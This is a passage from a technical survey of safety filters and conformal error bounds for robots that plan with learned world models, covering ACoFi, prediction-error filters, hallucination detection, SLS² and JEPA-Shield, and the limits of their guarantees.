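The other signals use what the robot observes as it moves. The errors within one run are not exchangeable, especially if the floor becomes slippery halfway through. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does without exchangeability by adjusting the bound after each step. Let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the latest score exceeded its bound (a miss) and 0 otherwise. The method updates a working failure rate,

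$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

and takes as the next bound $q_{t+1}$ the score that a share $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ of the past scores stay below. With a target of $\alpha = 0.2$ and a step size of $\eta = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the bound, and a hit raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss.

After $T$ steps, the share of misses differs from $\alpha$ by at most

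$$\frac{\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\} + \eta}{T\eta} = \frac{17}{T}$$

with these settings. That is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. The result holds for any sequence of scores, even one chosen to cause trouble, because the bound becomes infinite when $\alpha_t$ reaches zero, and an infinite bound cannot be missed. But it covers only the average over time. All the misses could fall in the half-second before a crash.

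### Checking the critic against itself

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai apply this method to the safety values. Their filter, ACoFi, checks whether the critic's estimate $Q(z_t,a_t)$ was too high. Once the robot has acted and encoded the next image as $z_{t+1}$, the filter computes an updated estimate and a score:

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma \min\{\ell(z_t),\, V(z_{t+1})\}, \qquad s_t = \max\{Q(z_t,a_t) - R_t,\; 0\}.$$

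If the critic expected a safety value of 0.8 and the updated estimate is 0.5, the score is 0.3. Adaptive conformal inference turns the past scores into an allowance $q_{t+1}$, and the filter accepts the planner's next action only if

$$Q(z_{t+1}, a_{\text{plan}}) > q_{t+1} + \gamma\epsilon + (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_{t+1}).$$

The filter becomes stricter after the critic's estimates have been too optimistic and looser when they have been accurate. It needs no ensemble or retraining.

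Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car whose speed and steering varied at random, although both were fixed during training. They counted the steps on which the learned safety value was below the limit. When both speed and steering varied, ACoFi averaged 2.4 such steps per run of about 600, compared with 3.4 for a filter with a fixed threshold. The differences were larger in a harder environment, where a car drives to goals among fixed and movable obstacles.

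| Filter, 1,000 steps per run | Steps with an unsafe value | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, target rate 0.2 | 36 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, target rate 0.1 | 20 | 0.8 |

ACoFi was much stricter than the fixed threshold and reduced the number of goals the car reached only slightly more, but both filters cut that number by about four fifths or more. The safety counts also depend on the learned safety value, whose accuracy is in doubt, and do not record collisions. The guarantee depends on the same value. It ensures that, in the long run, the planner's action leads to a learned value below the limit on at most a share $\alpha$ of the steps, but the learned value can be positive in a state from which failure is already unavoidable.

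A critic's values can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, because $R_t$ contains the critic's own estimate for the next state. The car in the earlier example had to begin its tightest turn 0.52 m before the obstacle. On a road where the car moves at 1.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s, the radius of that turn grows to 1.2 m, and the car has to begin it 0.70 m before the obstacle. A critic trained at the normal speed still gives positive values between 0.70 and 0.52 m. As the car crosses this stretch, the filter compares one wrong positive value with the next and finds little difference. The value turns negative only after the crash has become unavoidable.

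### Measuring the prediction error directly

The camera can show that the car has moved too far even when the critic's values look consistent. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal compare each predicted latent state $\hat z_t$ with the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the actual image:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert .$$

Adaptive conformal inference turns the errors so far into a radius $q_{t+1}$, which they cap at $q_{\max}$. The filter then looks for the least safe state within that radius of the next prediction:

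$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{z} V(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - \hat z_{t+1} \rVert \le \min(q_{t+1}, q_{\max}).$$

It executes the planner's action only if $\bar V$ exceeds the usual threshold. Each step runs as follows.

1. Encode the new image, measure the error of the last prediction, and add it to the record.
2. Update the radius.
3. Predict the next latent state for the planner's action.
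4. Search for the lowest safety value within the radius by gradient descent, returning to the edge of the set whenever a step leaves it.
5. Execute the action if that value is high enough, and the fallback action otherwise.

When the model predicts well, the radius is small and the filter behaves almost like an ordinary one. At the start of a run, the filter has not yet observed any prediction errors, so it uses the full radius $q_{\max}$. Cao and Bansal set this cap from held-out trajectories, as is done for UNISafe's threshold. A larger cap protects against larger errors, but it also lets the search find latent states that correspond to no real scene, which makes the filter needlessly cautious.

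Like a smooth filter, the method needs a safety value that declines gradually, so it trains the margin with the gradient penalty from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*.

Their guarantee limits how often the error exceeds the radius, but it is loose, so the case for the method depends on its experiments. For their real robot, they chose a 20% target for the adaptive bound and 25% for each of the two calibration levels. For a run of 150 steps, or ten seconds, the theorem then guarantees that, with 75% probability, the error exceeds the radius on at most 56% of the steps (20% + 25% + 17/150). It also assumes that the run resembles the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter takes recovery actions, because those runs included none.

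### A slippery road

The first experiment uses a Dubins car and a world model trained on 1,500 runs at normal speed. In the test, a slippery zone multiplies the speed by 1.5. Cao and Bansal compare the ordinary latent filter, UNISafe, ACoFi and their own filter on this task. The first three let the car hit an obstacle.

The disagreement among UNISafe's networks hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the collision. A map of the disagreement over many positions and headings showed no visible difference between the inside and outside of the zone. Every network had learned the normal speed, so they all predicted the same wrong position. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, which means the critic's safety estimate did not fall during those steps. The prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the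 fallback policy steered the car away in time.

This is one illustrative case, designed to expose the weakness of the other two signals.

### The arm and the vase

In the second simulation, an arm must put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which had failed. Cao and Bansal first tested the filters under the training conditions, so the only errors came from the model's own imperfections. Their filter had the fewest violations and a success rate comparable to the others'. The ordinary filter sometimes intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover.

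They then made the model's predictions systematically wrong, either by halving or doubling the time each prediction covers or by feeding the model camera images up to four steps old. Under these shifts, UNISafe had the fewest violations but left many episodes incomplete. Its networks disagreed so often in this more complicated scene that the fallback policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had more violations than UNISafe but the highest success rate, and it was much safer than the ordinary filter and ACoFi. Its share of incomplete episodes also rose, because the task policy had not learned to continue from the positions where interventions left the arm.

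Disagreement was too low on the slippery road and too high in the arm task, so a designer cannot assume that it will err toward caution. Which filter is better for the arm depends on the harm a violation could do. A few more violations may be acceptable if the arm might break a vase and the robot finishes its work, but UNISafe's stalling would be better if a person is standing next to the arm.

### The tomato and the dustpan

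In the hardware test, a robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and a run counted as a violation if the tomato landed outside. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 350 successful and 150 failed recordings. They then replayed the actions from 20 successful and 20 failed recordings under each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

| Condition | Failed recordings that the filters rescued |
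|---|---|
| Same as in training | All four filters rescued a substantial number |
| Sudden, forceful throw | Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe rescued many, the ordinary filter and ACoFi few |
| Camera images ten steps old | Cao and Bansal's filter rescued the most, and the next best filter half as many |

UNISafe did well on the forceful throw because the action was unlike anything in the data, and disagreement between the networks detects such actions. With delayed images, every image resembled the training data and the networks agreed, although the scene had changed in the two thirds of a second since the camera recorded it. The replays also could not show UNISafe's main weakness, that the robot can get stuck as it did in the simulation, because a recording continues regardless of what the filter does.

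The search for the worst state adds time to each step. A step took 40 milliseconds with Cao and Bansal's filter and 17 to 18 milliseconds with the others. All of them stayed within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps per second.

### How late the warning comes

The robot can measure a prediction error only after it has happened. The adaptive radius adds more delay because it depends on the whole record of errors. Suppose a robot has had 100 ordinary steps, its working failure rate is at the target of 0.2, and then every prediction becomes badly wrong. With the settings from the arm experiments, the first three large errors barely change the radius, because they are such a small share of the record that the bound still falls among the ordinary errors. After the fourth, the working rate has dropped from 0.2 to 0.04, and the radius jumps to the size of the new errors. At 15 steps per second,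 these four steps take about a quarter of a second.

This delay is acceptable for a robot that slides towards an obstacle over several seconds, but not for one that knocks over a glass in a single step. A larger step size would shorten the delay but make the radius less stable. Another option is to keep only recent errors in the record, so that a long period of accurate predictions counts for less.

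### Predicting where a model will hallucinate

Some errors are predictable before the robot acts. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 simulated tasks and studied its hallucinations. These are predictions that look realistic but do not match what happens, and the paper distinguishes three kinds. The model may represent the scene incorrectly before predicting anything, for example by reconstructing a new maze with the walls of an old one. Its predictions may not depend on the action, so that every plan leads to the same predicted future. Or a rollout may include an impossible event, such as a ball in the game Pong that returns to play after a point.

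They propose three warning signals that need no labels and no extra networks. One decodes the predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again, and measures the change:

$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - \mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(\hat z)) \rVert .$$

This model generates each prediction by removing random noise in several small steps, and the other two measures are based on that process. One is how much the estimate still changes between the later steps, and the other is how much the result varies with different starting noise. All three measures rise when the scene contains a lot of movement, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the typical amount of movement.

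On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value with the quality of the rollout. The signals were also tested on picking out tasks on which the model hallucinates, measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a bad case above a good one. They scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for rollouts that diverged from the true scene. But the amount of movement alone scored 0.80 and 0.93, so the new signals add almost nothing for diverging rollouts. These scores also compare whole tasks, while a safety filter has to find the bad moment within one run, which is harder.

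*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) checks individual predictions. It adds noise to real next states and trains a network to estimate the direction $s$ back towards a realistic one, given the current state. At run time, $\lVert s(\hat z_{t+1} \mid z_t) \rVert^2$ measures how far a prediction would have to move to become realistic. The paper counts predictions with errors above the median as hallucinations, so half of them are hallucinations by definition. With DINO-WM, the measure separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 on the Wall task and 0.69 in a maze. The network also shows which parts of the image are wrong, and moving a prediction in the direction $s$ reduced single-step error by 6% and 3% respectively.

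Such a detector cannot recognise a prediction that is realistic but false, such as a car moving at its normal speed on the slippery road. Alrasheed and colleagues also tried inferring the action from the predicted states, but on Wall this did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.49. Tian and colleagues' round-trip check uses the same idea and worked well on the same task with the same type of model. The results probably differ because the actions did. Tian and colleagues checked plans that a search had pushed to extremes, whereas Alrasheed and colleagues used recorded trajectories, on which the model's predictions usually fit the action even when they are wrong. Alrasheed and colleagues have not yet tested their method with a robot controller.

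### Repairing the model with new data

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination comes mainly from missing data, and their fixes support this. Their tasks differ greatly in length, so the 20 longest supplied 26% of the training images and the 20 shortest only 0.7%. Their first fix was to continue training on the existing recordings with equal weight for each task, which made the model's rollouts more accurate and more sensitive to the action.

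Their second repair collects data where the model is weakest. The agent rolls out candidate action sequences in the world model, picks the one with the highest $u_r$, and executes it. They collected 50 trajectories this way for each of 10 new tasks, retrained the model, and scored a CEM planner's performance with the retrained model on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data for the 10 new tasks | Planner's score |
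|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| Random actions | 0.23 |
| Actions with the highest $u_r$ | 0.33 |
| Expert runs, or human play | 0.36 |
| All sources combined | 0.39 |

Adding data from random actions made the planner worse than adding none, while targeted data gave more than half the improvement that data from experts or human players gave. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain. All the experiments also took place in simulation. On a real robot, an agent that seeks out the actions whose outcomes it predicts least accurately would end up in the situations where its safety filter is least reliable.

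### Matching the signal to the error

For unfamiliar objects and actions, a filter based on ensemble disagreement is the best choice, because it can stop an action before the robot tries it. It is most reliable when the model predicts only one step ahead from a fresh image. Before relying on the filter, an engineer should run the robot on ordinary tasks with it on and count the incomplete episodes, because operators will soon turn off a filter that stalls the arm on familiar work.

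The robot should use observed prediction error to detect changes that leave the scene looking normal, such as worn brakes, a wet floor, a heavier load or a delayed camera. It should move slowly at first in new conditions so that the first few errors do no damage. Disagreement and prediction error fail in different situations, so it makes sense to use both, although Cao and Bansal compared them but did not test them together.

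ACoFi is suited to cases where the world model is sound but the critic is inaccurate, for instance because the critic's training ended too early. It adds little overhead to an existing filter, but it should not be the only protection against changed dynamics.

If the model keeps making the same error in the same place, collecting new data is a better remedy than a stricter filter, which would make the robot avoid that place permanently. None of these signals can reveal a hazard that the encoder has dropped from the latent state, so detecting one takes a probe or a second sensor.

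## Planning with calibrated error bounds

The adaptive filters in the previous section widen their safety buffer after the model fails during operation. A planner can instead set the buffer beforehand, based on the size of the model's errors on recorded data. It then keeps every plan far enough from the failure set that errors of that size would not put the robot inside it.

### Tubes and constraint tightening

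Suppose a robot must stay 0.5 m away from a pedestrian, and its prediction of the pedestrian's position is wrong by at most 0.3 m. If the robot plans to stay 0.8 m from the predicted position, the true distance will be at least 0.5 m. The circles of radius 0.3 m around the predicted positions form a tube. Control engineers call the increase from 0.5 m to 0.8 m constraint tightening.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, apply this to any constraint $c(x,y) \ge 0$ on the robot's state $x$ and the pedestrian's position $y$. If moving the pedestrian by one metre changes $c$ by at most $L$, and the prediction error is at most $q$, then

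$$c(x,y) \;\ge\; c(x,\hat y) - L\,\lVert y-\hat y\rVert \;\ge\; c(x,\hat y) - Lq .$$

A planner that requires $c(x,\hat y) \ge Lq$ therefore satisfies the original constraint whenever the bound holds. The value of $q$ comes from split conformal prediction, so the plan is safe with a chosen probability.

Errors in the robot's own motion are harder to handle because they add up. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall, and each step ends up to 10 cm from where the model predicted. If the robot executes its plan blindly, it can be 1 m off after ten steps. If it instead observes its position after every step and corrects half of its deviation $d_k$ from the plan, then

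$$d_{k+1} = 0.5\,d_k + e_k, \qquad |e_k| \le 10 \text{ cm},$$

and the deviation never exceeds 20 cm. The tube is now 20 cm wide on each side instead of 1 m, so the robot can plan to go much closer to the wall. In exchange, it has to keep 10 cm of movement per step free for corrections. If it can move 50 cm per step, the plan may use only 40 cm.

### An older kind of bound

Before conformal methods reached latent planning, safety filters often relied on a statistical model that reports its own uncertainty. In Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, the model returns a prediction $\mu(x,a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x,a)$. The method assumes that, with high probability, the true dynamics $f$ satisfy

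$$|f(x,a) - \mu(x,a)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x,a) \quad \text{for all states } x \text{ and actions } a \text{ at once.}$$

The filter then rules out every action after which a backup policy would exceed a cost limit under at least one model that fits these bounds. It picks the remaining action closest to the proposed one.

Because the assumption covers all actions at once, it holds for whichever action a planner chooses, no matter how many actions the planner compares. But it is a strong assumption about a neural network, and recorded data alone cannot confirm it for unrecorded actions. A conformal bound avoids this assumption but covers only a new transition that resembles the recorded ones.

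### SLS²: learning and scaling the error set

Nath and colleagues build conformal bounds into a robust control method called system level synthesis. Their planner, SLS², works entirely in latent space. They tested its safety on three simulated tasks: a two-jointed arm that must avoid certain angles (Reacher), an arm that moves a cube without lifting it too high (Cube), and two arms that carry a rope over an obstacle (Rope).

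A world model may predict some latent numbers much better than others, so a single error radius would be too large in most directions. Nath and colleagues therefore describe the errors with a covariance matrix $\Sigma(s,a)$, which gives their spread in each direction for the state $s$ and action $a$. (Here $s$ is the latent state together with its recent change.) The matrix only has to get the shape roughly right, because conformal prediction sets the size. Each held-out transition with prediction error $e_i$ gets the score

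$$r_i = e_i^{\top}\,\Sigma(s_i,a_i)^{-1}\,e_i .$$

For an accepted failure rate $\delta$ over a plan of $T$ steps, $q$ is the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta/T) \rceil$, and the error set is the ellipsoid of all errors that score at most $q$. If the spread is 1 in one latent number and 3 in another, and $q = 9$, the ellipsoid extends 3 in the first direction and 9 in the second.

Only the Reacher experiments used a neural network for $\Sigma$. Cube and Rope used one fixed matrix for all states and actions, so their error sets are no larger during difficult movements than during easy ones.

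### A calibrated classifier and a limit to familiar states

The planner also needs a margin function, which can be wrong too. Nath and colleagues train a classifier on equal numbers of rendered safe and violating images. They use held-out violating images to find a threshold $\eta$ that a new violating image's score exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. The planner treats a latent state as safe only if $\ell(z) \ge \eta$.

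The calibrated bound limits the share of violating states that pass the check. The share of accepted states that are violating also depends on how many of the proposed states are violating. Suppose the classifier accepts 5% of violating states and 90% of safe ones. If a tenth of 1,000 proposed states are violating, 5 violating and 810 safe states pass, so 0.6% of the accepted states are violating. If the robot works right beside the hazard and nine tenths of the proposed states are violating, 45 violating and 90 safe states pass, so a third of the accepted states are violating.

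The planner must also keep the whole tube inside an ellipsoid fitted around the recorded latent states and sized to contain 90% of them, so that plans stay where the calibration data are relevant. An ellipsoid suits this model because training pushes the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution. The limit applies only to states, so an unusual action can still pass if the model predicts that it leads to a familiar state.

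### Choosing the plan and the feedback together

In the example with the wall, a correction of one half was an arbitrary choice. SLS² optimises the corrections along with the plan. Let $\bar s_k$ and $\bar a_k$ be the planned states and actions, and let $\Delta s_k$ and $\Delta a_k$ be the robot's deviations from them. The planner replaces the network by a straight-line approximation around the plan,

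$$\Delta s_{k+1} = A_k\,\Delta s_k + B_k\,\Delta a_k + E_k w_k, \qquad \lVert w_k \rVert \le 1,$$

where $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the network's slopes and $E_k$ stretches the unit ball into the calibrated error ellipsoid. It then chooses matrices $\Phi$ that determine how each past error affects every later state and action:

$$\Delta s_k = \sum_{j<k} \Phi^{s}_{k,j}\, w_j, \qquad \Delta a_k = \sum_{j<k} \Phi^{a}_{k,j}\, w_j .$$

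For the robot at the wall, the first error can shift the next three positions by up to 10, 5 and 2.5 cm, and these are the first three entries of $\Phi^s$. Adding the effects of all past errors gives the tube. The safety condition on the planned latent state $\bar z_k$ becomes

$$\ell(\bar z_k) \;\ge\; \eta + \sum_{j<k} \big\lVert \nabla \ell(\bar z_k)\,\Phi^{s}_{k,j} \big\rVert ,$$

where the sum is the most by which the errors so far can lower the safety score, to a straight-line approximation. The limits on the actions tighten in the same way. The optimiser can meet the condition by moving the path away from the hazard or by correcting errors more strongly, which leaves less of the action range for the plan.

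SLS² uses very small latent states because of the size of these matrices. With 24 numbers per state and ten steps, the state responses alone contain about 32,000 numbers. They would contain about two million with LeWorldModel's 192 numbers per state.

At each time step, an MPPI search provides a starting plan, and the solver improves it with one round of optimisation instead of iterating until the plan converges. This saves time, but the resulting plan may not satisfy the full nonlinear constraints exactly.

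### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem concerns the tubes $\mathcal R^s_k$ for the states and $\mathcal R^a_k$ for the actions:

$$\Pr\big( s_k \in \mathcal R^s_k \text{ and } a_k \in \mathcal R^a_k \text{ throughout the plan} \big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

At each step, the error lies outside its ellipsoid with probability at most $\delta/T$, so the probability that this happens at any of the $T$ steps is at most $\delta$. If every error lies inside its ellipsoid, the robot stays in the tube, because the feedback was designed to handle such errors.

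The result depends on three conditions.

- **Exchangeability.** The error at every executed step must be exchangeable with the calibration errors.
- **The right ellipsoid.** The planner computes each ellipsoid at the planned state, but the error occurs at the actual one. With a fixed matrix the two ellipsoids are identical, so this condition holds automatically for Cube and Rope. For Reacher it is an assumption.
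- **Straight-line dynamics.** The feedback has to be correct for the linear approximation. Where the network curves, the approximation adds an error of its own, which the calibrated ellipsoid does not include.

The theorem also bounds only the chance that the robot leaves its tube. If the classifier labels an unsafe state as safe, the robot can stay in its tube and still violate the constraint, so the total chance of a violation can exceed $\delta$.

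Nath and colleagues set the failure level to 10% for Reacher and Cube and 40% for Rope. The guarantee for a whole Rope plan is therefore only 60%, although the rope avoided the obstacle in every test run. The guaranteed plans are also short. At the recorded frame rates, they last 0.1 seconds (five steps) for Reacher and 0.5 seconds (ten steps) for Cube and Rope. The optimisation does not constrain where a plan ends, so a plan can satisfy the theorem and still finish in an unrecoverable state.

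### How much data a bound needs

A 10% failure level over 20 steps allows 0.5% per step, which requires at least 199 transitions, as in the earlier example. In general, a finite bound requires $n + 1 \ge T/\delta$.

| Failure level for the plan | Steps | Level per step | Fewest transitions, one score per step | Fewest trajectories, one score per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 0.5% | 199 | 9 |
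| 1% | 20 | 0.05% | 1,999 | 99 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.01% | 9,999 | 99 |

These are the minimum numbers of calibration scores, and a bound computed from so few is unreliable. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* that the actual coverage varies with the calibration set drawn. With 199 independent scores, there is a 13% chance that the true failure rate per step is above 1%, twice the intended rate. With 1,999 scores, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

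Nath and colleagues collected between 80,000 and 200,000 transitions per task, far more than the minimum, and used half to learn the error shape and half to scale it. But consecutive steps of a recording resemble each other. The rope recordings average about 80 steps, so the 40,000 transitions that set the scale come from roughly 500 recordings and carry less information than 40,000 independent transitions would. The researchers also describe the calibration data as held out in the main text, but in the appendix they describe it as coming from the same expert runs that trained the models. If the world model had trained on those transitions, its errors on them would be unusually small, and so would the bound.

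### One score for a whole trajectory

The last column of the table belongs to a different method. Cleaveland and colleagues give each recorded trajectory a single score, its largest weighted error over all steps:

$$R = \max\big( \alpha_1 R_1, \dots, \alpha_T R_T \big) .$$

Here $R_t$ is the prediction error at step $t$ and $\alpha_t$ is a weight. If a new trajectory scores at most $q$, the error at every step $t$ is within its bound $q/\alpha_t$, so the allowed failure probability doesn't have to be divided among the steps. Exchangeability is also easier to justify for whole trajectories than for single steps, because whole trajectories can be independent.

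The gain from this depends on how strongly errors are correlated across steps. If the errors at 20 steps were independent, a 0.5% rate per step would lead to a 9.5% rate per trajectory, so dividing the 10% among the steps would make the tube only slightly wider than necessary. But if the trajectories that exceed their bounds do so at every step, the rate per trajectory is only 0.5%, and the tube is much wider than it needs to be.

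The weights are necessary because errors usually grow with time. With equal weights, the error at the last step determines nearly every score, and the first step gets a bound as wide as the last. Cleaveland and colleagues use a separate part of the data to find the weights that make the bound smallest.

However, a trajectory score measures the errors of recorded action sequences, without the corrections that a new feedback controller would make. SLS² needs only one-step errors, so it can compute how any feedback would reduce them.

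### JEPA-Shield: a tube in physical coordinates

*JEPA-Shield* uses trajectory scores for parking a car or a tractor with a trailer. The calibration compares the motion decoded from predicted latent states with the vehicle's true motion, so one bound covers the combined error of the world model and decoder.

Each of 1,000 held-out trajectories gets the score

$$R = \max_{h,\,d} \frac{|\text{error in coordinate } d \text{ at horizon } h|}{\sigma_{h,d}} .$$

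The coordinates are position and heading, with separate headings for the tractor and the trailer. The scale $\sigma_{h,d}$ is the largest error in the training data for that coordinate and horizon, and it replaces Cleaveland and colleagues' optimised weights. For a failure level of 5%, $q$ is the 951st smallest score, and the tube extends by $q\,\sigma_{h,d}$ in each direction. If $q$ is 0.8 and the scale for the sideways position after two seconds is 0.5 m, the vehicle may be up to 0.4 m to either side of its predicted path.

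In physical coordinates, uncertainty about an angle translates into uncertainty about position. If the heading of a 5 m trailer is uncertain by 5 degrees, its rear end can be up to 0.44 m to either side, even on a straight path. The planner leaves room for this because it checks every constraint at the worst point in the tube.

### Keeping only the part of a plan that allows a stop

Like the filters with backup policies, JEPA-Shield accepts an action only if the vehicle could still brake to a stop afterwards. Each step of a plan is a 0.2-second block of actions. It treats every candidate plan as follows.

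1. Check the sequence that consists only of backup actions. If even that fails, report a failure.
2. Replace the first block with the planner's first block, add braking after it, and check the tube of the whole sequence.
3. Extend the planner's part by one block at a time, each time with new braking at the end.
4. Stop at the first sequence that fails, and return the last one that passed, including its braking.

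If the plan becomes unsafe at its fifth block, for example, the planner keeps at most four blocks and then brakes. Braking is always the backup, whereas Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter searches for a backup plan. Every candidate is now safe according to the tube, so the search wastes no samples on plans it would have to discard.

### Why the average needs its own check

The planner then averages the candidates, as MPPI does, so it can steer into the post between two good routes even if every candidate is safe. Turning can cause the same problem. Suppose a robot faces a wall 0.5 m away. One plan turns it 180 degrees to the left, and another turns it 180 degrees to the right. Both then drive it 1 m away from the wall, to the same place. The average of the two plans is to turn 0 degrees and drive 1 m, which takes the robot into the wall.

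Averaging safe action sequences reliably gives another safe sequence only if the set of safe sequences is convex, meaning it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its members. Obstacles and turning both make the set non-convex. JEPA-Shield therefore applies the same check to the final average and returns only the part that passes.

*JEPA-Shield* proves that the returned sequence, if executed without replanning, has at least a 95% probability of satisfying the constraints at the end of every block. The proof assumes that the first backup sequence passed the check, that the decoded obstacles cover the real ones, and that the final plan is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. The guarantee covers only the ends of blocks, and the vehicle travels 0.3 m between them at its top speed of 1.5 m/s.

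### A planner does not choose at random

A search tends to select plans with favourable errors, as shown earlier, and a calibrated tube does not prevent this. Suppose a planner compares 200 plans, half of which go through a gap that is too narrow while the other half take a slower detour. The tube fails for 5% of all plans. If these failures are independent and make the plans look safe, about five of the plans through the gap pass the check. They are faster than any detour, so the planner executes one of them. The robot therefore collides nearly every time, even though the tube fails for only about 10 of the 200 plans, which matches the 5% rate.

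The same problem arises wherever people use conformal bounds to select the best candidates. In the drug-screening example in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, the true effects of drugs that look highly effective may fall outside their intervals far more often than the nominal error rate. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that policy selection favours risk estimates that are too low, and that choosing a policy by its prediction sets voids the sets' guarantee.

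For the tractor and trailer, JEPA-Shield draws 640 candidates in each of six rounds, 3,840 in total. For the rope, SLS² runs an MPPI search that draws 12,288 sequences before the optimisation begins. A guarantee for all 3,840 candidates at once would have to divide the 5% among them, which requires at least 76,799 calibration trajectories instead of 1,000. Each candidate would also have to resemble the recordings, but candidates in later rounds depend on the results of earlier ones.

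*JEPA-Shield* states this limit. Its guarantee does not hold for all candidates at once, and applying it to the chosen plan requires the further assumption that this plan is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. That is doubtful, because those trajectories use actions that an expert or a controller recorded rather than actions the search selected. Nath and colleagues' safeguards, the varied calibration runs and the restriction to familiar states, do not correct for selection either.

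| | SLS² | JEPA-Shield |
|---|---|---|
| What the bound covers | One-step latent errors | Decoded motion over a whole plan |
| Assumption about the chosen plan | Its errors are exchangeable with the calibration errors at every step | It is exchangeable with the recorded trajectories |
| Replanning | The theorem covers one plan with its feedback | The proof covers one plan without replanning |
| End of the plan | No condition | The vehicle can stop |
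| Errors in recognising hazards | Calibrated separately, outside the theorem | Not covered |

### Remedies for selection

Prinster and colleagues limit how far a new policy may depart from one already known to be safe. If no action is more than $\beta$ times as likely under the new policy as under the safe one, the new policy's violation rate is at most $\beta$ times as high. For example, if the safe policy fails 1% of the time and $\beta = 3$, the new policy fails at most 3% of the time. Their method uses data from the safe policy to find how large $\beta$ can be, and it accounts for having chosen $\beta$ from that data. It requires the probability of each action under each policy, which a search like CEM does not provide directly. They tested the method on answering medical questions, active learning and designing biological molecules, but not on controlling robots.

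The error bound can also depend on where the plan goes. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (2024) explains that a single bound cannot distinguish plans through regions where the model is accurate from plans through regions where it is unreliable. With finite data, an exact guarantee for every individual state and action is impossible unless the error set contains everything, so the method divides the states and actions into regions and calibrates each one separately. This would stop a planner from exploiting the regions with the largest errors, but each region needs its own data, and the planner can still exploit model errors within a region.

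### Replanning changes the question

Neither guarantee covers how the robots run, since both systems replan after one step or block. In one of JEPA-Shield's tests, the tractor and trailer took 25.4 seconds and 127 plans to park. With a 5% failure chance per plan, the total exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee for the whole manoeuvre. Dividing the 5% among the 127 plans would take at least 2,539 calibration trajectories. Collecting that many is feasible, but the tube would be wider, and each new plan would still have to be exchangeable with the recordings.

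Lindemann and colleagues calibrate for the whole mission. They divide the failure level by the number of steps in the mission so that, with the chosen probability, every one-step prediction is within its bound. But the planner gets new predictions and new bounds after each observation, and there may be no plan that satisfies them, even though the last plan satisfied the old ones. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) avoids this by letting the planner use the least restrictive of all the bounds computed so far for a given moment, so that new information never rules out the existing plan.

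Replanning also affects other people's behaviour. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions do not change how pedestrians move, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one. A smaller tube lets the car drive faster, which changes the pedestrian's behaviour and therefore the tube. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) breaks this circular dependence by changing the plan gradually.

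1. Start with a tube that is known to be wide enough, say 2 m around the pedestrian's predicted path.
2. Execute the resulting plan many times and measure the pedestrian's actual deviations.
3. Compute a new conformal radius from these runs.
4. Add the most by which the next change of plan could shift the pedestrian's path, then make that change and repeat.

If a small change in the car's acceleration can move the pedestrian by at most 0.2 m, the next tube is made 0.2 m wider than the one computed from the data alone. The same idea could apply to a world model, whose errors also depend on the plan. But it requires a known limit on how strongly the plan affects the outcome, which is hard to establish when objects make contact. It also requires a lot of data, with at least 231 runs per update for a 10% failure level that holds with 99% confidence.

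### Obstacles in the wrong place

Even a perfect tube does not prevent a collision if the planner has the obstacle in the wrong place. JEPA-Shield assumes that the unsafe areas it decodes do not move during the plan. Training penalises a missed obstacle more than a false one, which reduces the risk, but no calibrated bound covers the decoder's remaining errors. If the decoder puts the edge of a parked car 20 cm too far back, the vehicle can stay in its tube and still hit the car. One could also calibrate the decoder and enlarge the decoded areas accordingly, but *JEPA-Shield* leaves this to other work.

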